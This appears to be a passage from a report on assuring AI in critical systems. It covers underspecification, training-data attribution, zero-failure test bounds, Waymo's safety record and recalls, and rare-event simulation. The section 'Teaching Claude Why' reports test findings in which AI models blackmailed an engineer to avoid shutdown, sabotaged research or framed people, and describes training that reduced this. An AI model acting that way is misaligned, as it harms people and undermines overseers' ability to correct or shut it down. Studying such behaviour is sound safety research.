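Ten versions of a medical system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina differed only in the random starting values of their last training stage. Their accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two versions had almost identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one, where the same alarm threshold would have corresponded to a different probability of disease in each version. The size of the effect is uncertain because only 287 images came from the new camera.

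Collecting more of the same data may not help, as an example from epidemiology shows. In a standard model of an epidemic, β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. If β is 0.5 and D is 4, the rate is 0.25 a day. If β is 0.3 and D is 20, it is also 0.25. The early case counts are therefore the same, and collecting more of them can't distinguish the two versions. But at the peak, about 15% of the population is infected in the first version and about 53% in the second. Forecasters choose between them using other evidence, such as how long patients remain infectious.

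The pneumonia model's error about asthma was different because the misleading pattern was in the records, so retraining would have reproduced it. When the data leave the choice open, retraining can produce different answers. Developers can therefore look for underspecification by training several copies and comparing their responses to unusual inputs. Disagreement among the copies is a clear warning. Agreement is only weak evidence that they are right, since ten pneumonia models could have made the same error about asthma, and ten missile classifiers that all used the logarithm would all have raised the alarm.

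Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two language models with identical final training in good behaviour can adopt different values if they were previously trained on different documents about the principles they were meant to follow. An earlier stage of training can therefore decide what a later one leaves open. An auditor who examined only the final training data could not have told the models apart.

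### Tracing an answer back to training examples

Data attribution estimates how a system's output on a given input would change if developers retrained it without certain training examples. Developers can see the output by running the system, but attribution shows what that output depends on. If a classifier recognises a simulated submarine launch only because of a dozen recordings from one test range, developers have less reason to trust it to recognise a launch from somewhere else.

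The oldest approach, the influence function, comes from the statistics of the 1970s. It estimates how much a system's output would change if part of the data were removed, without redoing the calculation. If a system outputs the average of ten readings, the average is 5, and one reading is 14, removing that reading would give an average of 36 ÷ 9 = 4, a change of −1. The influence function estimates the change as (5 − 14) ÷ 10 = −0.9. The estimate is close because only a tenth of the data is removed, and it gets worse as that share grows.

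For a neural network, the corresponding formula is

influence of example z on input q = (gradient for q) × H⁻¹ × (gradient for z)

The loss measures how wrong the network's answer is, and a gradient describes how the loss on one example responds to small changes in the network's internal numbers. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss over all the training data rises when those numbers change. Dividing by H accounts for the other examples, which constrain some of the numbers more tightly than others. A positive result means removing z would make the answer to q worse.

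The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with neural networks. H is also far too large to invert in a big model, so researchers use approximations.

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, avoided the formula by training 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of the same 50,000 pictures. For every test image, they then fitted a simple sum in which each training picture adds or subtracts a fixed amount if it was included. The correlation between the predicted and actual average outputs was above 0.99. Each network took only 17 seconds to train, so the whole set would have taken about a week on one machine with eight processors. Repeating this for a large language model would be infeasible.

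The same work measured how easily changes to the training data alter individual predictions. For about half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training pictures, or 0.4% of the total, was enough to make the classifier wrong. Mislabelling 35 pictures, whether deliberately or by mistake, was also enough. These were common objects such as cats and lorries, with thousands of training examples each, whereas a rare threat would have far fewer.

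### MAGIC and its cost

The most accurate method of the past two years, *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), works backwards through every step of a completed training run. It calculates exactly, without mass retraining, how a slight change in the weight of each example would have affected the final output. To test it, Ilyas and Engstrom removed many different random subsets, each 1% of the training data, retrained the model without each one, and compared the actual loss on a test input with the predicted loss. The rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for the best older methods. It was 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, where the older methods did no better than guessing.

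The Gemma result covers only the last stage of training, which taught the model to follow instructions. The method does not show how the answers depended on the much larger body of text used in earlier training. The predictions also became less accurate as the share of removed data rose towards 20%, because the method assumes that the effects of separate examples add up.

Ilyas and Engstrom obtained these figures by keeping every random choice in training the same. Without that, the expected error of any attribution method has two parts:

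expected squared error = (prediction − average outcome)² + variance between training runs

A better method can reduce only the first part. The variance comes from the random seed, so knowing more about the data cannot remove it. D'Amour and colleagues measured this same variation, and in most of their tests it was larger on unfamiliar inputs.

MAGIC takes three to five times the computing time of a full training run for each input. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to spread that computing time over many inputs by analysing combinations of them. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual effects for 500 inputs, again with 1% of the data removed.

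| Method | Backward passes through training | Image classifier | Small language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |
| Cheaper version | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Cheaper version | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

The version that uses a tenth of the passes keeps less than 40% of the correlation. A developer therefore has enough compute to analyse a few important scenarios precisely, but not the thousands that an alarm system might face.

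Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, proves that his method can predict the effect of deleting a small set of training examples to any chosen accuracy, provided the model's output does not change too sharply when the training data changes. Halving the error takes roughly four times the computing resources. So far he has checked the condition only in a few experiments with microgpt, a tiny language model.

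Gunn also warns that tests with random removals may not show the effect of removing many closely related examples. That effect is more useful to know for alarm systems, because a developer would like to know how the system would have behaved without any simulated submarine launches, or without the recordings from one faulty sensor. Removing a random 1% of the data takes out only a small share of each kind of example, and the remaining examples can usually make up for the loss.

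### Attribution on facts and unusual inputs

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether the training examples that influence functions pick out are the relevant ones. They trained small language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (word fragments), once with all the text and once without the sentences that taught a certain fact or point of grammar. They then took cases that only the model trained on all the text got right and looked at the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores.

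On average, the influence methods favoured the sentences that mattered. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the top ten sentences were the right kind. For facts, such as which city is the capital of Poland, the figure was at most 35%, and in a model trained on Wikipedia it was at most 26%. Most of the other sentences that the steadiest method chose there mentioned only half of the fact, such as Warsaw without Poland. For another grammatical pattern, a simple keyword search found the right sentences every time, while the best influence method reached only 30%.

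By a rough calculation from the published percentages, models trained on all the text had learned about 110 of the tested facts in one collection and 660 in the other. Sindlinger and colleagues then deleted every sentence they could find that linked the two halves of a fact, and many that mentioned only one half. The retrained models still got more than half of these facts right. They may have guessed some from related facts, and the search will have missed some unusual wordings. Either way, searching the training data for a topic is an unreliable guide to what a model has learned about it.

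There is little evidence on how attribution performs with unusual inputs. The Gemma experiment came closest to testing this, since its test inputs were exam questions from outside the training sets, but nobody had chosen them for being rare. *Influcoder* (2026) describes a faster method that trains a second model to imitate slower influence calculations. After some minutes of preparation, the method cuts the time for one search from 15 minutes or more to about seven seconds, but the paper reports that its performance drops significantly on data unlike its training data.

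Attribution can also be used to flag unfamiliar inputs as they arrive. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a test of whether any example in a trusted set can explain a model's answer. The method makes small random changes to the model's internal numbers and checks whether its error on the new answer rises and falls with its errors on the trusted examples. If it doesn't, the answer probably has some other source, and a person should look at it. This could help with odd combinations of readings, but it would be less useful when a false alarm closely resembles a real one. If sunlight on a cloud produces the same features as a burning rocket motor, trusted recordings of real launches will explain the alarm, and the test won't flag it.

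### Estimating accuracy without labels

After a system goes into use, its developers often lack the correct answers for new inputs. Several methods try to estimate accuracy without them. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses the model's confidence. Suppose a classifier gets 90% of its labelled examples right, and 90% of all those examples, right or wrong, have a confidence above 0.7. If only 75% of new inputs have a confidence above 0.7, the method predicts an accuracy of 75%. Across a range of image and other datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

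A second approach estimates error rates from how often models disagree. When two models disagree about an input, at least one is wrong, so frequent disagreement implies frequent errors. The figures from D'Amour and colleagues allow a rough check. On ordinary photographs, their first group of models had an error rate of 24.1%, and pairs disagreed on 16.0% of images, a ratio of about 1.5. Applying that ratio to the 51% disagreement on unusual settings predicts an error rate of 77%, and the true rate was 74%. For the larger models, the same calculation predicts 55%, and the true rate was 48%. These are good estimates for inputs so different from the training data, and the method requires no labels for the new images.

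No method can estimate a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled data without assumptions. A warning system might receive 100 unfamiliar tracks and call all of them missiles with 99% confidence. Its inputs and outputs would be the same whether the tracks were missiles or reflections, so nothing calculated from them could show whether the system was right. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) lists assumptions that researchers have used to make such estimates possible. Some assume that the base rate is known or has hardly changed. Others assume that the model is still calibrated on the new data, or that only some of the features have changed their relationship to the correct answer.

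A crisis could break all of these assumptions at once. An attack becomes more likely by an unknown amount, the enemy may use unfamiliar weapons, and the system's confidence is what the operators want to check. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) similarly criticizes existing methods for taking all their evidence from the model under evaluation, whose biases grow under distribution shift. It proposes adding a second, general-purpose model as a guide. Like a second sensor, this model helps only if it does not make the same mistakes as the first.

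Even a perfect estimate of overall accuracy would be of little use for a rare threat, because a classifier that missed every launch would still be right about nearly all tracks.

### "Teaching Claude Why"

Language models learn from so much text that nobody can list the situations it covers, but their developers still need to know whether training in one kind of situation will carry over to another. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models from the AI company Anthropic sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, and other companies' models did similar things. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace the Claude models' behaviour mainly to a gap in the training data. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations, while in the tests the models acted on their own with software tools.

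Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of additional training, then measured how often it misbehaved in three sets of dilemmas, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| A similar amount, with answers that also explain the ethical reasons | 3% |
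| About 85 million tokens with such explanations | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people who face a dilemma themselves | About 1% |

The examples of advice looked much less like the tests, since the AI in them took no action and faced no temptation of its own, yet they worked as well as 28 times as much material that closely resembled the tests. The wording of the answers also mattered. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

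The model trained on advice also did better in a broader automated assessment of its behaviour, whereas training on dilemmas like those in the tests brought no comparable improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had been trained on test-like dilemmas and had a blackmail rate close to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Two models can therefore get almost the same high score on one test but behave differently elsewhere, as the image classifiers of 2020 did.

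Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles and on invented stories about AIs that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Claude also misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, a seemingly trivial detail.

These results support only limited prediction. Training that explains reasons seems to carry over further to new situations than training that only demonstrates the right action. But the researchers learned this by trying many datasets, and they found several of the results surprising. They do not fully understand why the methods work, they experimented mainly on smaller and older models, and they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not test. For O'Hanlon's imagined AI, the findings suggest that the reasoning in Cold War texts might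 have mattered as much as the responses they prescribed. The findings do not establish whether that holds for nuclear warning. A later section describes how language models have behaved in simulated crises.

### Scoring predictions made in advance

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a proposal published by the research organisation GovAI, Chan suggests testing whether people can predict a model's behaviour beforehand, since it is easy to explain afterwards. An administrator gives participants the results of one set of tests on a model. The participants predict how the model will do on a second set, which they are not allowed to run, and a judge compares their predictions with the results.

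In Chan's main example, a developer asks a regulator for permission to release a high-risk model. The regulator designs new tests with more varied inputs, describes them to the developer in a supervised room, and asks it to predict, yes or no, whether the model will succeed at each task. If the developer's predictions are little better than chance, its assurances about the model's safety deserve less trust. The regulator might then demand more testing, require closer monitoring or block the release.

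Scoring the predictions is the difficult part. Chan suggests comparing the developer's predictions with those of a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size. Underestimating a dangerous ability is worse than overestimating it, but a heavy penalty for underestimates would encourage developers to exaggerate. The judge could discourage this by also assessing the reasoning behind each prediction.

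Chan reports no trial of the proposal and acknowledges that it may not be worthwhile. Developers might learn more by putting the same effort into additional tests. If almost nobody can predict a model's behaviour, establishing that once would be useful, but examining every developer separately would have little point. Chan recommends that companies start with small internal trials, since they already run the necessary tests.

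If failures are rare, predictions would need a different scoring rule, because someone who always predicted success would nearly always be right. A control group would reveal this problem, because its members could score just as well by making the same prediction. The administrator could also choose equal numbers of failures and successes, but would first have to find enough failures.

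## How much testing a rare failure requires

Rare failures are hard to collect, but a test that finds none still sets an upper limit on how often they happen. That limit depends on the number of trials, and showing that a failure is very rare can take more trials than anyone can run.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of all cases, and a tester tries n of them, chosen at random and independently. The chance that the system handles one case correctly is 1 − p, so the chance that it handles all n correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance:

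(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one failure occurs.

Only trials of a rare situation count towards estimating how often a system fails in it. Northrop Grumman's track filter discarded no real events in its study, but the study may have included only about 83 of them. If so, the filter could still be discarding up to 3.5% of real missiles.

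Bloomfield and Rushby explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025) that the tester must also draw cases at random from the mix the system will meet in use, reproduce its real surroundings and know the right answer every time. Trials can easily fail to be independent. If a tester makes 30,000 signals by adding slight noise to 300 recordings, and the noise never changes the system's answer, the test amounts to 300 trials and the limit is 1%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) analyses a related problem, in which one failure changes the chance that the next trial fails.

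### Rare cases missing from the test

A look-alike event that makes up 1 in 10,000 signals is absent from a random test of 1,000 signals with probability

(1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905

About nine in ten such tests would therefore reveal nothing about how the system handles the look-alike, even if the look-alike always triggered a false alarm. A test of 30,000 signals would contain three examples of it on average. Showing that the system mishandles fewer than one in ten of them takes about 30 examples, or about 300,000 random signals. A tester who already knows about the look-alike can record or simulate 30 examples directly, as the next section describes.

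Suppose instead that there are 1,000 different kinds of rare event, each making up one signal in a million. A test of 30,000 signals would contain about 30 of these events, enough to roughly estimate the failure rate for the whole group. But any particular kind would have a 97% chance of being absent, so we would learn little from the test about how the system responds to that kind.

### The case against relying on tests

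Two papers from 1993 argue that testing cannot establish the reliability that the most critical systems need. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers aircraft software whose chance of failure on a ten-hour flight must be one in a billion. Such software would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before failing, so testers would wait over a million years to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

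Engineers usually fix the faults they find, so reliability should improve during testing. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to data from an earlier experiment in which one program's failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over five repairs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

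Testing finds the most frequently triggered faults first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives figures for a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

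Another possible remedy is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, far more failures coincided than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. Testing cannot easily rule out such joint failures. In an example from Butler and Finelli, they are 1,000 times as common as independence predicts, yet 100 years of testing would probably not produce one.

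These arguments apply less strongly to systems that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing that would take more than a million years for a system with ten inputs a second would take 16 days for a system with one input a month, if each test takes a tenth of a second. They consider this optimistic, because slow systems usually need longer for each input and someone has to check every answer. For an alarm system, false alarms are easier to study than missed events. Missile-warning crews examine about 78,000 potential events a year, so ordinary operation can reveal a lot about false alarms, but the chance of missing an attack depends on a situation that has never occurred.

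Much faster computers have made very long simulated tests practical. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that doubt then shifts to whether the test equipment and the answers used to mark the results can be trusted. They also deny having set one numerical limit for all systems. What testers can show depends on the system and on the evidence they can practically collect.

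### What prior evidence adds

The zero-failure bound ignores everything known about a system before the test. A Bayesian calculation includes it. In a simple version of Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the chance that a system runs for another t hours without failing is

(b + t₀) ÷ (b + t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the length of the test, in hours without a failure, and b is the number of failure-free hours that the earlier evidence is worth. An observer with no earlier evidence sets b to zero. After a test of 1,000 hours, the chance of another 1,000 hours without failure is then 50%. To expect a million hours at even odds after the same test, the observer must start with earlier evidence worth 999,000 hours. The test contributes only 0.1% of the total.

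Conservative Bayesian inference uses a different kind of prior evidence. The assessor states only what they can defend, such as 95% confidence that the system contains no faults at all. The calculation then assumes the least favourable failure rate for the remaining 5%. Let c be the confidence that there are no faults, and x the chance that a faulty system would pass the test. The chance of no failure over a further period k times as long as the test is

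[c + (1 − c) × xᵏ⁺¹] ÷ [c + (1 − c) × x]

The least favourable x is an intermediate value, because a very faulty system would probably have failed the test and a nearly perfect one will probably keep working. The table gives the chance of no failure after a perfect test, with the least favourable x in the last two rows.

| Prior confidence that there are no faults | Next period as long as the test | Next period ten times as long |
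|---|---|---|
| No prior evidence | 50% | 9% |
| 50% | At least 83% | At least 60% |
| 95% | At least 99% | At least 96% |

Bloomfield and Rushby use the 95% case to argue that after n hours without failure, another 10n are likely. That is correct, but nearly all of that likelihood comes from the prior. Even without a test, 95% confidence that there are no faults guarantees at least a 95% chance of no failure over any period, and the test raises this only to 96%. Testing contributes more to forecasts over shorter periods.

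This is one reason for releasing a system in stages, which Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. A new aircraft type may fly a billion hours over its lifetime but only 100,000 in its first year. They estimate that 10,000 hours of testing could justify the first year, and the record from that year would help justify the next. The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects to bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulating experience, and points out that the first users face the greatest risk. Bloomfield and Rushby accept the second point, but consider the method ethical if the risk is tolerable from the start.

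### Where the prior comes from

The conclusion then depends on whether the 95% is justified, and a good record with earlier products is only weak support for it. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n projects, someone who started with no opinion should put the next project's chance of success at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Reaching 95% therefore takes 18 successes in a row. A success here means that the product proved ultra-reliable, which could take decades to confirm.

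Bloomfield and Rushby look for the justification in the design. Engineers identify the hazards, write requirements that deal with them, and show that the program meets those requirements and does nothing else harmful. They present this in an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim to its evidence. Aircraft makers work roughly this way, and Bloomfield and Rushby think the aircraft safety record supports the approach. But in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found it "astonishing" that engineers still could not agree on what following a major safety standard proved about a system's reliability.

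This kind of prior is very hard to defend for a trained classifier. Nobody can read the rule it has learned, and its developers usually know it makes mistakes, so they cannot be 95% confident that it has no faults. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) therefore adapts conservative Bayesian inference to driverless cars whose records include failures. Even with this method, the assessor needs a reason to believe, before the test, that the failure rate is low.

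### Layers of defence

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that developers should trust the AI component as little as possible. They propose surrounding it with guards, which are simpler systems that check its behaviour and step in when it breaks a safety rule. If engineers can understand and verify these guards, the whole system can be safer than the AI component alone. Volvo's emergency braking, which Uber had switched off before the crash in Tempe, could have acted as such a guard.

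They contrast this with trying to make the AI itself trustworthy through careful training and testing. They expect most real systems to need both approaches, because a guard often has to perceive the world too. A guard on a driverless car must recognise other road users, which usually takes machine learning. It may then fail on the same difficult scene as the system it guards. The experiment with 27 programs showed that developing programs separately does not make their failures independent.

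Layered defence works best when a system can fail safely, as a faulty train can by stopping. A missile-warning system has no such safe state, because a missed attack and a false alarm may both be disastrous. A guard that blocks doubtful alarms will also block some real ones, so its designers face the same trade-off between these errors as the designers of the alarm. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge the related limit that recovering from failures and learning from them is not a strategy for systems that are too important to fail.

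Littlewood and Strigini describe respected colleagues who think that putting a probability on design faults wastes effort and encourages self-deception. Others have defended certifying systems without proof of a one-in-a-billion failure rate because such proof is so difficult to obtain. Littlewood and Strigini answer that a calculation showing how little anyone knows about a system before its release is useful to the people deciding whether to release it.

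### Mileage estimates for driverless cars

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as people. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure bound, driverless cars would have to cover 3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

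That distance now looks achievable. By June 2026, cars operated by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares its crashes on ordinary streets with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

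The first row is based on about 183 Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,024. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used legally required crash reports and publishes the data so that others can check it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, found a similar reduction of 81% in injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles (IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*). This is strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the streets they normally use.

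There is much less evidence on deaths. Waymo does not report them separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. At the 2016 national rate, human drivers would have been involved in only about three deaths over the same distance. The public may also expect self-driving cars to be far safer than human drivers, and Bloomfield and Rushby think 100 or even 1,000 times safer is a plausible target. For a target of 100 times safer, the bound requires 27.5 billion miles without a death.

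### Closed freeway lanes

In the same year, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones. The Washington Times (2026) lists 13 cases from the company's recall filing: six in the Phoenix area in April, when cars passed signs warning of ramp closures, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between the cones closing a lane. Waymo gave two possible causes in the filing: the software had failed to recognise the zone, which is a perception problem, or it had been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", which is a problem with how the software weighted different errors.

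Waymo paused freeway driving in several cities in May, and on 16 June it began updating the software so that cars would detect and avoid freeway construction zones, according to a recall summary, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026). The problem returned in the autumn. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) counts eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In one case, three cars entered an active construction zone near Burlingame, California, "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions", according to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, quoted in ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

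California barred the cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then suspended freeway trips nationwide. It also recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. At the end of November, it had no permanent remedy and was still keeping the cars off freeways. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing.

No one could have predicted these failures from the injury record. The comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, where Waymo has still driven few miles. Waymo had allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). None of the autumn incidents injured anyone, so they would not have raised the injury count even if it had covered freeways.

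An average can also hide failures in a rare scene even when it includes that scene. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car comes to a closed lane once in 100,000 miles, always drives into it, and injures someone in 1 of every 100 such cases. Over 271 million miles, this would cause about 27 injury crashes. The overall injury-crash rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.77 per million miles, and the advantage over human drivers would fall from 82% to 80%, which would still be an excellent record for a car that failed at every closure.

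Waymo argues that at millions of miles a week its cars regularly meet most of the difficult situations that human drivers do, and that its crash rate would not be so low if the cars could not handle them. This argument is good for situations that happen often and cause many injuries, such as pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars, but weak for those that are rare or usually end without harm. An outsider cannot calculate a failure rate from the eleven autumn incidents without knowing how many closed lanes the cars handled correctly.

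### Software updates and new conditions

Strictly speaking, a test result applies only to the version of the software that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair could make a system. They see no way to regain confidence except to run the repaired version for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

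Waymo's 271 million miles combine many software releases. The company says that dividing them by release would leave too few miles for firm conclusions, and that it evaluates each release separately before using it. For example, if the current release had driven 10 million miles with no serious-injury crash, it might still be no safer than human drivers. They would have about two such crashes over that distance, so a car as safe as they are would have about a 12% chance of having none.

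Discarding all earlier evidence after every update would be excessive if most of the system stayed the same. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes conservative Bayesian methods for carrying evidence over from the old version, provided the assessor can justify assuming that the new one is an improvement. With hand-written software, an engineer may be able to show which functions a change affects. Retraining a neural network can change its outputs for inputs unrelated to the reason for the update, so the assumption is harder to defend. Waymo's June update was meant to be an improvement and may well have been one, but the cars still entered closed lanes.

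A change in conditions can have the same effect as a change in the software, because a system's overall failure rate is an average over the kinds of case it meets:

failure rate = sum over all kinds of case of (share of cases × failure rate for that kind)

Suppose a warning system handles every signal correctly except one type of harmless signal that resembles a threat, which always causes a false alarm. If that type makes up 1 in 10,000 signals in peacetime, the failure rate is 0.01%. If military exercises during a crisis make it 100 times as common, the same software fails on 1% of signals. A peacetime test of 30,000 signals would typically record about three false alarms. That gives a fair estimate of the peacetime failure rate but understates the crisis rate by a factor of 100.

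## Finding failures in simulation and proving their absence

Testers can make rare events happen more often in a simulator, but they then have to correct for this to estimate the failure rate. Importance sampling and multilevel splitting both make this correction. Adaptive stress testing finds examples of failures but doesn't estimate their rate. Formal verification can prove that a stated kind of failure never occurs within a given range of inputs. Most of the examples below come from ACAS X, a family of systems that warn pilots of a possible mid-air collision.

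### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions common in the simulator, then reduces the weight of each result to match:

weight of a run = natural probability of its conditions ÷ simulated probability of its conditions

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs.

Suppose a sun glint like the one that misled the Soviet satellite in 1983 occurs in one of every million observations. Testers put a glint into 10% of 10,000 simulated observations. About 1,000 runs then contain a glint, and the system raises a false alarm in 300 of them. Each of these runs has a weight of 0.000001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.00001, so the estimate is

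300 × 0.00001 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0000003

or 3 false alarms in 10 million observations. The random error is about 6%. Without importance sampling, 10,000 runs would almost certainly contain no glint at all. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for plain simulation: estimating a failure probability of 1 in 10ʳ to within 10% takes about 10ʳ⁺² runs. For this false alarm, that means roughly 330 million.

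However, the natural probability of a glint is an assumption. If glints are ten times as common as assumed, false alarms from glints are also ten times as common as estimated, and no number of simulated runs would reveal the mistake. A later section applies importance sampling to language models, where natural probabilities are also hard to establish.

### Failures that never appear in the sample

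The estimate of 3 in 10 million counts only the failures that occurred in the runs. Suppose the system also fails whenever a certain fault garbles its data, which happens once in 100,000 observations. The 9,000 or so runs without an added glint follow natural frequencies, so there is a 91% chance that none of them contains the fault. The testers would then report 3 failures in 10 million when the true figure is 103. If the fault appeared once, its run would have a weight slightly above 1, and the estimate would jump to about 1 in 9,000, far too high. The average over many studies would be correct, but any one study would probably be misleading.

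If the simulator cannot produce a fault, the estimate omits it no matter how many runs are made. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) notes that the method is valid only if the simulated conditions include every condition in which the system fails. Programs that adjust their sampling during a run can also concentrate on the failures they find first. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes a test problem with three separate failure regions, where an existing method missed the third and gave biased estimates. Sampling unusual conditions more widely made the third region easier to find.

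In *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, recommends a procedure that accounts for missed failures. One of its researchers developed the procedure with a team at the University of California, Berkeley. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) describe it in detail in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*.

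A statistical model first learns from each run where the boundary between success and failure seems to lie, and proposes new runs near it. Testers then draw a share α of their runs from the region where the model expects failures and the rest from natural conditions. No weight can then exceed 1 ÷ (1 − α). Finally, they calculate an upper limit on the failure rate:

upper limit = m + √(2V × ln(2/β) ÷ N) + 7 × ln(2/β) ÷ [3 × (N − 1) × (1 − α)]

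Here m is the average weighted result, V is its variance from run to run, N is the number of runs and β is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong.

In the glint example, with α at 0.1 and β at 0.05, the first two terms add up to about 3.5 in 10 million. The last term, which allows for failures the runs may have missed, is about 1 in 1,000. The guaranteed limit is therefore about 3,000 times the estimate. Lowering the last term to one in a million would take nearly ten million runs. Importance sampling makes the estimate for a known danger much more precise but does little to rule out unknown dangers.

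Dietrich and colleagues tested the procedure on two simulated systems. In the first, a car had to brake behind another car. They computed a supposedly safe set of distances and speeds by assuming hard braking, then simulated gentler braking. The true failure rate was about 0.8%. With 100 times as many runs, the gap between the procedure's calculated limit and the true rate shrank about 100-fold, compared with tenfold for a limit from plain simulation.

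The second system was a small drone that had to stay within a range of heights, and importance sampling helped only slightly. After a million runs, the limit on the failure rate was 1.38% with importance sampling and 1.43% without it, when the true rate was about 1.37%. The statistical model had missed some of the failures. DNV mentions "tighter bounds" for the drone but does not give these figures. Both systems failed in about 1% of runs, so neither experiment shows how the procedure performs when failures are as rare as one in a million. DNV clearly states the main conditions, which are that the simulator has to resemble the real system and the assumed natural frequencies have to be right.

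### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting, also called subset simulation, breaks a very rare event into a series of more common ones (*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025)). It requires a risk score, a continuous measure of how close a run came to failing. For two aircraft, this could be the smallest distance between them.

Testers simulate 1,000 encounters and keep the 100 in which the aircraft came closest. The distance that separates these 100 from the rest is the first level. They restart each of the 100 from the moment it reached that level, several times over and with new random events, until they again have 1,000 runs. They then keep the closest 100 of those, and so on. If the 100 closest runs in the sixth round all end in a near-collision, the estimated probability is

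0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001

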